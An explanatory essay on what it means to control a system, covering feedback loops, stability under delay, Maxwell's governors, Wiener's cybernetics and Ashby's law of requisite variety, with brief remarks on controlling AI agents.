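# What It Means to Control an Intelligent System: Feedback and Socio-Technical Accounts

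## What does it mean to control something?

Control is the power to bring something into a wanted state or keep it there. People speak of controlling cars, furnaces, armies, budgets and their own tempers, and engineers, soldiers and managers have each developed a technical sense from the everyday one. In *The Control Revolution* (1986), James Beniger traces the word to a medieval Latin verb for checking something "against the rolls", the rolled paper on which officials kept their records (Whiki's *Beniger 1986* reproduces the passage). That old sense already involves comparing how things are with a statement of how they ought to be, as do most later senses.

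The technical senses have since diverged. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter in which control engineers describe their own discipline, notes that the term's meaning varies between communities and defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. One military writer defines it as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Two management theorists define it as the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategy. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) collect these definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and point out that a school teacher or a political party can be in control without any of the physical interventions an engineer relies on. They also complain that much of the writing about losing control of AI never defines control. Ordinary speech also fails to distinguish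 control from several similar relations.

### Causing, predicting and influencing

"Causation and control are not the same thing," the philosopher Dennett (2019) writes in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell but cannot correct it once it has left the barrel, whereas someone flying a model plane by radio can correct its course at any moment. Similarly, a storm can carry a boat forty miles off course without controlling it, because the storm has no destination for the boat and the wind does not shift to compensate if the crew start the engine and push back. A helmsman supplies far less force but, in ordinary weather, does control the boat.

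A person can cause exactly the result they want without controlling it. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who in practice hits the tee more often than the ball. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. His intention caused the home run, and the home run matched the intention, yet nobody would say he controlled where the ball went.

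Prediction and control can also occur without each other. Chin and colleagues give the example of the sunrise. Anyone who sets the goal that the sun should rise tomorrow will see it met, but humanity does not control the sun, because no action contributes to the result. A driver on a gusty road, meanwhile, keeps to the lane without being able to predict the next sideways push.

Influence is harder to separate from control, because a controller always influences what it controls. The pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2022) gives the example of someone who sets a thermostat to 90°F and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but it makes the furnace work noticeably harder. tsvibt describes this as a kind of control with "amplitude" but very little power over the outcome. In plainer terms, the thermostat controls the room's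 temperature, while the air conditioner only influences it. Without the furnace, the same air conditioner could control the temperature, so whether something has control depends partly on what else is acting.

### Four definitions

Engineers have the simplest definition. For Doyle and colleagues (1990), quoted by Chin and colleagues, control means adjusting an input, u, to make an output, y, "behave in a desired way". For a car, y might be the speed and u the angle of the throttle. This definition includes a purpose and a means, and it covers devices that never check their results. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini's engineering textbook, calls control "open-loop" when the controller ignores the output, and "closed-loop" or feedback control when the controller measures the output and uses the measurement. *Overview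 of the Field* defines control more strictly, with feedback as part of the definition, so an open-loop device on its own would hardly count. The engineering definition implies that somebody desires a certain behavior from y, but it doesn't specify who, or what happens when two people desire different things.

Klaus Krippendorff, who compiled a dictionary of cybernetics, defined control much more broadly. His entry, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control* prints, counts as control anything that constrains a variable, sets a system's parameters or has "a directing influence" on what a system does. He adds that any one-way communication involves control of the receiver by the sender. This definition covers laws, advertisements and traffic lights, which the engineering definition handles awkwardly, but it doesn't mention a goal or success. Read literally, it makes the storm a controller,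 because the wind constrains where the boat can be. Similarly, under some of tsvibt's trial definitions, a message controls anyone who reads it and revises their beliefs by a sensible rule. tsvibt says this might be right but is a little counterintuitive.

Principia Cybernetica Web has a longer entry, also titled *Control*, by Turchin, Heylighen and colleagues (1996). It still treats control as one-way but restores the goal. The controller can change the controlled system in any way, including destroying it, but the controlled system can affect the controller only through the controller's perception of it. The controller compares that perception with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. When two systems control each other, Turchin and colleagues count two such asymmetric relations.

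In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett defines control in terms of wants. Roughly, A controls B if A can get B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. The restriction to normal states means that a driver can control a car even though the car cannot fly. The word "whichever" rules out cases such as someone who can only send a boat north. The definition does not specify how dependable the ability has to be, and one could object that a thermostat seems to control temperature without wanting anything. Dennett generally handles such cases with the intentional stance, which he describes in *Philosophy Now* as a strategy of interpreting an object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Under that interpretation, a thermostat "wants" to maintain a certain temperature.

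An account of control need not refer to wanting. Winning argues in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* that a biologist may call the value a cell maintains its goal, but can explain the mechanism just as well by treating the cell's tendency to return to that value as a causal disposition. To distinguish control from other kinds of causation, Winning borrows MacKay's (1964) criterion that a controlling input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. Winning adds that the effect must depend systematically on some condition that the controller has detected. A helmsman's hand on the tiller in a storm meets these criteria, but the storm does not, because it supplies the energy without detecting anything.

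Shepherd's account measures how much control an agent has, which the ideas above do not. On this account, an agent's control in carrying out an intention is the rate at which the agent would succeed across a large and well-selected set of circumstances. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his control is 0.11. He lands within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.46 and 0.82 by those looser standards. Frankie would score close to zero across circumstances in which the pitch was an inch higher or one mile an hour faster.

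It is hard to say when a set of cases is "well-selected". Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, says that the set is large enough when further cases no longer change the measure much, and that whoever chooses it should specify which conditions stay fixed and which vary. The choice still depends partly on the interests of the person measuring, and Shepherd accepts that talk of Bill's total control refers to nothing precise. That seems right, since a pilot who has flown only in calm air may have an excellent score that is little guide to how they would fly in a thunderstorm. The account also concerns agents with plans, so it leaves out thermostats, though Shepherd grants that engineers and biologists use "control" in a similar way for systems whose processes drive them towards their goal-states.

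### Agents and AI agents

"Agent" also needs a definition. Nyholm (2022) reports in *A new control problem?* that Russell and Norvig's widely used AI textbook defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts in it in pursuit of certain goals. This definition is broad enough to include very simple devices. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that can generate their own goals with more or less autonomy, and contrasts them with control systems, whose goals are set by designers or natural selection. This distinction is difficult to apply in practice, because a system can take its overall task from a user and work out dozens of intermediate goals by itself.

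It is more convenient to use "agent" broadly, for any system that acts in pursuit of goals, whether or not it is conscious. Chin and colleagues take the same functional view when they say that a corporation can "want" to maximise shareholder value. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats agents' control over their own actions as a matter of degree. It distinguishes genuine actions from reflexes and digestion by whether mental states, such as an intention, make the difference to what happens.

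An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at the results and tries again. The agent is controlling the state of the program, and its user wants to control the agent.

### Steering, instructing and sharing control

Nyholm examines what people mean when they say that a human being controls something, and leaves the design of control systems to engineers. Such control can be more or less direct: a driver who turns the steering wheel has more direct control of a car than a passenger who asks a chauffeur to go right. People also control themselves both directly and indirectly. Most can raise an arm simply by deciding to, but nobody can will a bad mood away. People can control a mood only indirectly, by doing something they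 know usually helps, such as listening to jazz or running in the forest.

Indirect control through another person requires that person to be willing and able to follow instructions, as Nyholm's chauffeur is. Without the willingness there is only a request, and tsvibt excludes requests to free people from "cybernetic control", partly because a free person can refuse. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose view Chin and colleagues discuss, go much further. They hold that outsiders can never command a social system and can only "perturb" it, and they recommend watching how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to control by constraints and incentives. The mood example supports them. A person who puts on a record to cheer up is perturbing a system that can't be commanded, and if this works reliably, there seems little reason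 not to call it control.

Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and when tired, while a less skilled one keeps it only in good conditions. This robustness is similar to Shepherd's success rate, but it is not expressed as a number.

Nyholm's remaining observation is that control has several aspects, and he lists five:

- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions
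- whether one understands it, and in how much detail
- whether one can monitor it
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely, easily and often
- whether one can change, update or stop it

A person who had all of these aspects in full, over the widest range of circumstances, would have as much control as anyone could. Usually they are divided among several people. A taxi goes where the passenger wants, the driver watches the road and steers, a mechanic understands the engine, and a licensing authority can take the car out of service. Understanding belongs on the list even though none of the four definitions mentions it and plenty of people who could not explain a gearbox drive well. When the thing behaves in a new way, someone who does not understand it cannot tell which of the usual interventions will still work.

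### One heated office, two accounts

Take an office building with a gas boiler and a thermostat on one wall. The basic vocabulary of control fits it easily.

| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whatever senses a situation, compares it with what is wanted and acts to reduce the difference | The thermostat, with the boiler it switches |
| Controlled system | The thing whose state or behaviour a controller tries to hold or change | The building and the air in it |
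| Reference value | The state a controller tries to bring about | 19°C |
| Disturbance | Any influence, other than the controller's own action, that pushes the controlled variable (here the temperature) away from the reference value | A frosty night, an open window |
| Feedback | Information about the results of action that returns to the controller and shapes its next action | The thermometer reading after the boiler has run |
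| Control loop | The repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting | Read, compare, switch, read again |

Engineers distinguish the parts more finely. In the textbook by Franklin and colleagues, the controller is only the component that computes the signal. The "plant" is the process and the device that acts on it, so the furnace is part of the plant.

The feedback account comes from cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. It treats control as a loop that holds a variable near a reference value despite disturbances. An engineer using this account asks whether an office boiler can produce more heat than the building loses on the worst day of the year. The engineer also considers delay. *Overview of the Field* notes that a good thermostat switches off a little before the room reaches its target, because heat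 takes time to arrive. The position of the sensor matters too. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the wall behind the thermostat, and now his study gets very cold when dinner is baking on a cold day, because the loop controls only the temperature at the thermostat.

The socio-technical account comes from the study of technology and society. It treats people, organisations, rules and machines as one system because they produce the result together. Researchers in this tradition ask who can influence whose behaviour, and by what means, such as a design, a rule, a contract or a job description. In the office, they would ask who chose 19°C. Suppose the landlord chose it to save gas and fixed a locked cover over the dial. The staff have preferences about the temperature, a maintenance firm understands the system, the caretaker has the key to the cover, and only the landlord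 can replace the system. The question is harder to answer for some newer thermostats, which learn a temperature schedule from when the building is occupied, because perhaps no one chose the setting for seven in the evening.

The two accounts can describe the same event differently. A clerk who sits near the thermostat is cold and brings in an electric heater. In the feedback account, the heater is a disturbance that the loop handles well: the thermostat senses warm air and cuts the boiler, the reading stays at 19°C, and the far end of the floor gets colder. In the socio-technical account, the heater is one person's workaround for someone else's decision, and it leaves colleagues at the far end worse off. The engineer can correctly report that the temperature at the thermostat is under control, and the staff can also be right that they have no control over how warm they are.

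## How does feedback produce control?

Engineers relied on feedback for decades before anyone had a theory of it. James Watt fitted his steam engines with a governor, a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms that spun with a shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage narrowed the steam valve. When the engine slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control*, the year the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of them. His *On Governors* defines a governor as a part that keeps a machine's velocity nearly uniform despite changes in driving power or resistance. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) named his new science after the Greek word for steersman, which is also the root of "governor", by way of Latin.

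### Once round the loop

Suppose a mill owner disconnects half the looms from a steam engine. The drop in load is the disturbance, and it makes the engine speed up. The governor's balls rise, and their height measures the speed. The maker has arranged the linkage so that the valve has the right opening at the desired speed. The linkage therefore compares the speed with the reference value mechanically, and no separate part calculates an error. The valve narrows, the engine slows and the balls sink again. These steps happen continuously, and the description starts at the looms only for convenience.

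Wiener describes feedback as using the difference between the wanted pattern and the actual motion as a new input, which moves the controlled part closer to the pattern. This input has to reflect what actually happened, which may differ from what was ordered. Wiener gives the example of a railway signalman, who pulls levers to move distant switches and signals. A switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm, so each one has an indicator in the signal tower that shows its real position. Wiener compares this to the navy's rule that a subordinate repeats every order back. The comparison is imperfect, because repeating an order shows only that the sailor heard and understood it.

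A timer that runs the office boiler from five until nine in the morning is an open-loop controller because it doesn't measure the room's temperature. Wiener called the dancing figures on a music box, which work the same way, "blind, deaf and dumb" in a passage quoted in the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*. Suppose the office is 10 degrees too cold at five o'clock and the boiler has lost a fifth of its power since someone set the timer. The boiler supplies only 8 degrees of warming, so the staff arrive to a room 2 degrees too cold, and the same thing happens every day until somebody complains. A thermostat would detect the remaining 2-degree error and run the boiler again. The weakened boiler would supply another 1.6 degrees, leaving an error of 0.4, and each further correction would shrink the error again. For Wiener, the great advantage of feedback is that the result depends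 much less on the load and the condition of the equipment.

Open-loop action needs fewer resources, though, and it can be faster. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably over before a signal could travel from the snake's retina to its brain and back out to its muscles, so the snake cannot correct its aim mid-strike. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The conflict is partly resolved because the paper requires signals from the goal only "at some time", and the snake does look before it strikes.

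### Negative and positive feedback

Negative feedback opposes the departure from the reference value. Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. The terms describe the direction of the effect, not praise or blame.

A system designed to use negative feedback can behave as if the feedback were positive. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that chases a moving light. If it overshoots badly when the light turns, it receives a stronger signal to turn the other way, overshoots further, and eventually misses the light altogether.

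Let the error *e* be the number of degrees by which a room is too cold, so that *e* is negative when the room is too warm. Once per period, a unit that can heat or cool measures the error and adds *ke* degrees to the room's temperature, which leaves an error of (1 − *k*)*e*. (This is a simplification, since an ordinary thermostat only switches on and off.) The error dies away if *k* is between 0 and 2, because 1 − *k* is then between −1 and 1. Up to *k* = 1, the room approaches its target from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the previous error. A negative *k* gives positive feedback. With *k* = −0.2, for example, an error of 10 degrees grows to 12 and then 14.4.

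If the reading is one period old, the unit bases its correction on the previous error, so the next error is the current error minus *k* times the previous one. With *k* = 1.2 and a room that had already been 10 degrees too cold for a while, the two cases run as follows.

| Period | Error with a current reading | Error with a reading one period old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14 |
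| 3 | −0.08 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 5.2 |
| 5 | −0.003 | 19.1 |

The problem starts in period 2, when the room is 2 degrees too warm. The unit is still responding to the old report that the room was 10 degrees too cold, so it adds another 12 degrees of heat.

We can find the safe range of *k* by looking for errors that change by the same factor *r* each period. The rule then gives *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0, so *r* is (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*))/2. For *k* between 0 and ¼, both values lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades without swinging. Above ¼, the square root is of a negative number, and the error swings from side to side. The two values of *r* then have equal size and multiply to *k*, so each has size √*k*, and the swings shrink only if *k* is below 1. At exactly 1 they repeat forever (10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10). At 1.2 they grow by nearly a tenth per period, though the same correction would shrink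 the error if there were no delay. One period of delay has therefore halved the safe range, from 0 < *k* < 2 to 0 < *k* < 1.

Maxwell described the same thing happening to a real machine. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with an adjustable regulating power. Governors of this kind kept a coil spinning steadily in the experiments to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*. When Jenkin's governor was adjusted to regulate more and more rapidly, it eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell showed that a disturbance can grow or shrink, either steadily or while oscillating, and that the roots of an equation like the one above determine which. He could fully work out the conditions for stability only for equations up to the third degree, and he hoped mathematicians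 would take up the rest. Edward Routh did so in 1876 and Adolf Hurwitz, independently, in 1895.

A controller can cope with delay by making weaker corrections, predicting what will happen, or testing how the system responds. Wiener points out that a duck shooter aims at where the bird will be, so the error that matters is the distance between the gun's aim and the bird's predicted position. Drivers on an icy road give the wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a skid, and learn from the feel of the car how slippery the surface is and how firmly they can steer. None of these methods helps a controller that has too few different responses for the disturbances it meets, a limit described by W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety.

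### An error that stays

A stable loop can still settle away from its target. Suppose an open window cools the room by *d* degrees every period. With a current reading, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e* + *d*, and it stops changing when *ke* = *d*, so the room stays *d*/*k* degrees too cold. If the window cools the room by 1 degree per period and *k* is 0.5, the room settles 2 degrees below its target. The unit supplies heat only in response to an error, so it can keep offsetting the loss only if some error remains. A larger *k* reduces the shortfall, but the loop becomes unstable if *k* is too large. The shortfall must therefore exceed *d*/2 without delay and *d* with a delay of one period, so relying on old readings limits accuracy as well as stability.

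Maxwell divided regulators into two kinds on this point. He called a device a "moderator" if its resistance depended only on how far the speed was from normal. He calculated that a machine with a moderator settles at the normal speed plus (*P* − *R*)/*F*, where *P* is the driving power, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the regulation. This is the same as *d*/*k* above. By this definition, Watt's governor is a moderator. What Maxwell considered a true governor works a brake that keeps tightening while the speed is too high and keeps loosening while it is too low, so it can come to rest only at the normal speed.

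Engineers now call this integral action, because the controller responds to the accumulated error. If the unit in the draughty room starts keeping a running total of the errors and supplies an extra tenth of that total each period, the shortfall runs 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.7 and on towards zero, while the total climbs towards 10. At 10, a tenth of the total supplies exactly the 1 degree that the window takes away, even though no error remains.

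But an accumulated total keeps driving a correction after the error has gone, so a strong integral term brings the swings back. Maxwell's condition for Jenkin's governor requires enough friction in the moving parts relative to the strength of the brake, and he recommended hanging a weight in a thick liquid to supply that friction.

### Why machines and animals might share a theory

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the 1943 paper to an anti-aircraft predictor that Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. The device was meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. It was not a success, but to design it the two men had to describe people and machinery with the same mathematics, because a human gunner was part of the aiming system and a pilot was steering the target.

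Wiener and Bigelow began to suspect that ordinary voluntary movement works by feedback. Someone picking up a pencil decides to pick it up, but does not decide which muscles to contract and could not name most of them. The movement proceeds so that the remaining distance to the pencil keeps shrinking. If this is right, people should show the same faults as badly adjusted machines. They therefore asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was any condition in which a patient reaches for something, overshoots and starts to swing uncontrollably. Rosenblueth identified purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor sits still until offered a glass of water, then spills it in ever wider swings on the way to the mouth. Loss of feedback produces a different disorder. In tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis, signals about the position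 of the legs no longer reach the brain, so patients have to watch their feet to walk and fall over if blindfolded.

Wiener and Rosenblueth experimented on cats to test whether the resemblance between a shaking hand and an oscillating rudder was more than superficial. They loaded a thigh muscle until a tap set off a rhythmic contraction, measured how single impulses travelled round the circuit of nerve and muscle, and applied the methods that engineers used for oscillating machinery. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly fell between 12 and 17. This is good agreement for a theory designed for gun turrets, but the theory worked only on a logarithmic scale, and Wiener and Rosenblueth still wanted to confirm the result. They had also tested only a reflex in anaesthetised or spinal cats, which differs from purposeful action.

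On this evidence they thought that the material of a system mattered less than the path its signals take. "It was information that went around the circuit," as *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* puts it, and the energy involved did not matter. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore classify behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input. They count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because it works towards a final condition, but not a clock, which is orderly but has no such condition. They use "teleology", the old word for explanation by purposes, to mean only purpose controlled by feedback. The present error causes the movement, rather than the future goal. The neuroscientist Henry Yin has since used this point to criticise his own field. His *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* argues that one-way causation, from stimulus to response, does not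 apply to any system with negative feedback, because such a system's actions also alter what it senses.

### Loops inside loops

Few useful systems have just one feedback loop. Wiener discusses a problem from the engineer L. A. MacColl, how to steer a ship automatically by gyrocompass. In a simple design, the compass error opens the valves of the steering engine, so the rudder keeps turning as long as the ship is off course. By the time the bow points the right way, the rudder is turned far to one side, and the ship swings past its course. According to Wiener's analysis, this design is unstable at any strength of feedback.

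The solution is a second loop inside the first. The compass error now sets a target *angle* for the rudder, and the inner loop moves the rudder to that angle and stops it there. As the ship comes back on course, the target angle shrinks and the rudder straightens. The outer loop's output is the inner loop's reference value, and the inner loop doesn't measure the ship's heading. Temperature control in offices often works this way too. A central program sets a temperature for each room, and the room's thermostat maintains it.

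Wiener thought that the body needs a similar arrangement, because a reaching arm has many joints and a single feedback could not steady them all. Postural feedbacks work beneath the voluntary feedback to maintain muscle tone. As evidence, he cites the difference between two tremors. Purpose tremor appears only when the patient tries to do something, whereas the tremor of Parkinson's disease is typically worst at rest and often eases during a task, so much that some surgeons with the disease could still operate. Slower loops beneath these feedbacks keep body temperature, blood chemistry and much else within the limits of life, which is called homeostasis.

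### Do societies have thermostats?

From 1946 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch arranged meetings on feedback in New York for the Josiah Macy Foundation. They brought engineers and physiologists together with anthropologists and economists. McCulloch recalled that the meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown that feedback applied to goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". He also said the group was guilty of "gross ignorance". The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to devote himself to the social side.

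Wiener declined to extend cybernetics to society. He agreed that communication binds a society together and that circular processes run through it, but he doubted that anyone could measure them well enough. Social statistics cover short periods, and conditions change in the middle of them. The observer also disturbs what is observed, since "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market". Wiener also thought that large societies had remarkably little homeostasis. He rejected the belief that free competition steadies itself, because he saw a market with many players as a game of shifting coalitions and betrayals. He thought small communities did better because people there must go on living with their neighbours and feel the pressure of their opinion. In large societies the rich could buy privacy, as well as the newspapers and radio stations that would have to carry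 any correction. These are a mathematician's opinions with little data behind them, but they identify a real condition for social feedback. The people who could act on bad news must receive it and have some reason to care.

### Where does the goal come from?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor called the 1943 paper "highly original and provocative" but criticised its account of purpose. One difficulty is that the paper requires signals from the goal. Someone may purposefully search a drawer for a key that is in a coat, even though the drawer contains no key to send a signal. The usual solution is to say that the searcher compares what they perceive with a reference they already hold, as in Turchin and colleagues' definition of control. This leaves open how the searcher acquired the reference.

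Feedback explains how a system holds to a goal, and it works equally well for any goal. A homing torpedo will correct its course towards a hospital ship as efficiently as towards a destroyer if both give off the signal it tracks.

The cyberneticians reply, in part, that they never claimed otherwise, which is a fair defence but concedes the objection. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as" directed to a goal, admit that the phrase is vague, and put final causes outside the scope of their essay. Second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system, later took up the question of who does the interpreting.

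A more substantial answer is that loops can be nested. The thermostat's 19°C may be the output of another loop in which the landlord tries to hold down the gas bill, and the landlord's budget may come from a further loop at the bank. Each step explains one reference value by another, so the explanation must stop somewhere. In animals, it can stop at natural selection. Wiener notes that a change of half a degree in body temperature is generally a sign of illness and that a lasting change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. Animals whose bodies held a fatal temperature left no descendants, so nobody had to choose the setting. This explanation seems good for body temperature but poor for a goal such as writing an opera.

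Wiener did not think better feedback would help ensure that a goal is the right one. He described radio ratings, straw votes and opinion samplings as instruments for finding out what will make people buy a brand of cigarettes or vote for a candidate. Those feedback loops work, but he objected to the people who set their reference values. He later extended this concern to machines that learn.

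## What must a regulator have in order to succeed?

A controller with a clear goal, a good sensor and a stable loop can still fail, either because no available action leads to the wanted state or because the readings don't show which action to take. Engineers check for these problems by testing whether the system is controllable and observable.

A system is controllable if the available actions can take it from any state to any other. Two identical offices that share one radiator valve are not controllable in this sense, because the valve warms both equally and can't keep one at 22°C and the other at 17°C. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its sensor readings and a record of the controller's actions. A display of the two offices' average temperature isn't enough to work out the temperature of each, because it reads 19°C both when they are each at 19°C and when one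 is at 15°C and the other at 23°C. Working out the state may take several readings. For example, two readings of a car's position, a second apart, also give its speed.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define controllability and observability for a single step. A system is perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every target, at least one action leads there with certainty. It is perfectly observable if no two states can produce the same reading. If both conditions hold, a controller can bring the system to any chosen state without error. These definitions describe whether a controller could reach a state, but not how well a controller with only a few actions can cope with many disturbances. W. Ross Ashby worked on that problem in the 1950s.

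### Ashby's table

Ashby, a psychiatrist by training, used "regulator" to mean a controller that holds an outcome steady, and he treated regulation as a game between two players. One chooses a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair of choices. A simple office heater is an example. The room starts each night at 19°C, the weather cools it by 0 to 5 degrees, and the heater either stays off or adds 3 degrees.

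| Heat lost overnight | Morning temperature, heater off | Morning temperature, heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 19°C | 22°C |
| 1 degree | 18°C | 21°C |
| 2 degrees | 17°C | 20°C |
| 3 degrees | 16°C | 19°C |
| 4 degrees | 15°C | 18°C |
| 5 degrees | 14°C | 17°C |

With either setting, each of the six possible losses gives a different temperature, so a controller that never changes the setting gets six different outcomes. A controller can reduce this to three by leaving the heater off when the loss is 0, 1 or 2 degrees and turning it on when the loss is 3, 4 or 5. The room is then at 19, 18 or 17°C every morning.

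No rule for choosing responses can produce fewer than three outcomes. Any given outcome, such as 18°C, appears at most once in each column, so each response can produce it on at most one kind of night. With two responses, one outcome can cover at most two kinds of night, so six kinds of night need at least three outcomes. In general, with *n* disturbances and *m* responses, there are at least *n*/*m* outcomes, rounded up. To get the same outcome every time, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

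Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which gives the variety in bits. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. The six disturbances have log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of variety and the two responses have 1 bit, which leaves at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

The minimum cannot always be reached. A heater that added 6 degrees would give temperatures from 20 to 25°C, none of which occurs with the heater off, so there would still be six outcomes whatever the controller did. A heater that added 1 degree could reach the minimum of three outcomes, but they would be 15, 17 and 19°C. Because the law limits only the number of outcomes, not how far apart they are, it gives a necessary but fairly crude condition for good regulation.

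### The same limit in terms of information

Simple counting gives a once-a-decade frost the same weight as an ordinary night. Ashby also stated the law with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes probabilities into account. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to 0. Let *H*(*D*), *H*(*R*) and *H*(*E*) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and let *H*(*E*|*R*) be the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the response is known. The condition that no column repeats an outcome becomes *H*(*E*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*). The derivation is short:

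*H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) = *H*(*R*) + *H*(*D*|*R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*|*R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*)

The equality holds because both sides equal the joint entropy of *D* and *R*. The last step holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. Rearranging gives *H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*).

If the controller follows a fixed rule, the disturbance determines the response, so *H*(*R*|*D*) is zero and the lower bound on the outcome's uncertainty is *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*). If the controller chooses by coin toss, *H*(*R*|*D*) equals *H*(*R*) and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Varied responses therefore help only to the extent that they carry information about the disturbances. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

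He illustrated this with a choice between two heated water baths. He would test each for a day and buy the bath whose temperature record gave no clue to what had disturbed it. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn should have no idea what the weather is like outside.

### What the law does not require

The management theorists Max Boisot and Bill McKelvey later restated Ashby's law as one of "requisite complexity", which requires a system's internal complexity to match the complexity it faces. This is a stronger claim than Ashby's proof supports.

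A controller rarely needs one exact outcome. Ashby divided outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and required only that the regulator keep the outcome acceptable. If the staff are content with anything from 17 to 19°C, the heater with two settings succeeds on all six kinds of night. When *k* outcomes are acceptable, each can cover at most *m* disturbances, so *mk* must be at least *n*. In principle, 10 responses could deal with 10,000 disturbances if 1,000 outcomes were acceptable. Ashby thought lowering one's standards was a somewhat trivial solution, but often the standards were never strict, as with a driver who can be anywhere in the lane.

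The proof also assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Switching off a machine breaks this assumption. A printing press may jam in many ways, but cutting the power always leads to the same outcome, a stopped press. Ashby allowed for such cases. If an outcome can occur up to *r* times in a column, the minimum falls from *n*/*m* to *n*/(*mr*). Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* expresses a similar allowance, in bits, as *V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*, where *K* is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. A tortoise's shell and thick office walls both buffer in this way.

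An off switch is useful only if the stopped state is acceptable, as it is for an industrial press but not for an aircraft's engines in flight. The switch must also work whatever the machine is doing.

Finally, the disturbances may have less variety than they seem to. Suppose a draught, sunshine or a cold flask can disturb a water bath, and 400 of these events happen in a year. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a bath with three suitable responses can handle any of them by dealing with each event as it arrives. Ashby thought that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because their disturbances are so varied, and that size itself matters little. When a regulator's capacity and standards are both fixed, he thought it could succeed only if some such regularity was found in the disturbances.

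Anyone who argues that a controller lacks requisite variety must specify the disturbances, the responses and the acceptable outcomes. This includes anyone who argues that people could never control a superhuman AI.

### Managing with too few responses

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who called management the profession of control, applied the law to firms and governments. A manager has far fewer possible responses than workers and customers have ways of causing trouble. Beer argued that management is still possible under the law because managers attenuate (reduce) the variety of problems that reaches them and amplify the variety of their own responses.

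A shop attenuates variety when it sells three sizes instead of making everything to measure, and a firm does so when it requires every claim on the same form. These limits change what customers and staff do. A summary report also reduces the variety a manager has to deal with, but it doesn't change the underlying situation. In Beer's example, one hospital patient's fever would barely change the average temperature of all the patients, so the hospital has to monitor each patient and act on the one alarming reading. Anyone who checks only a sample of an AI agent's actions can likewise miss the one that matters.

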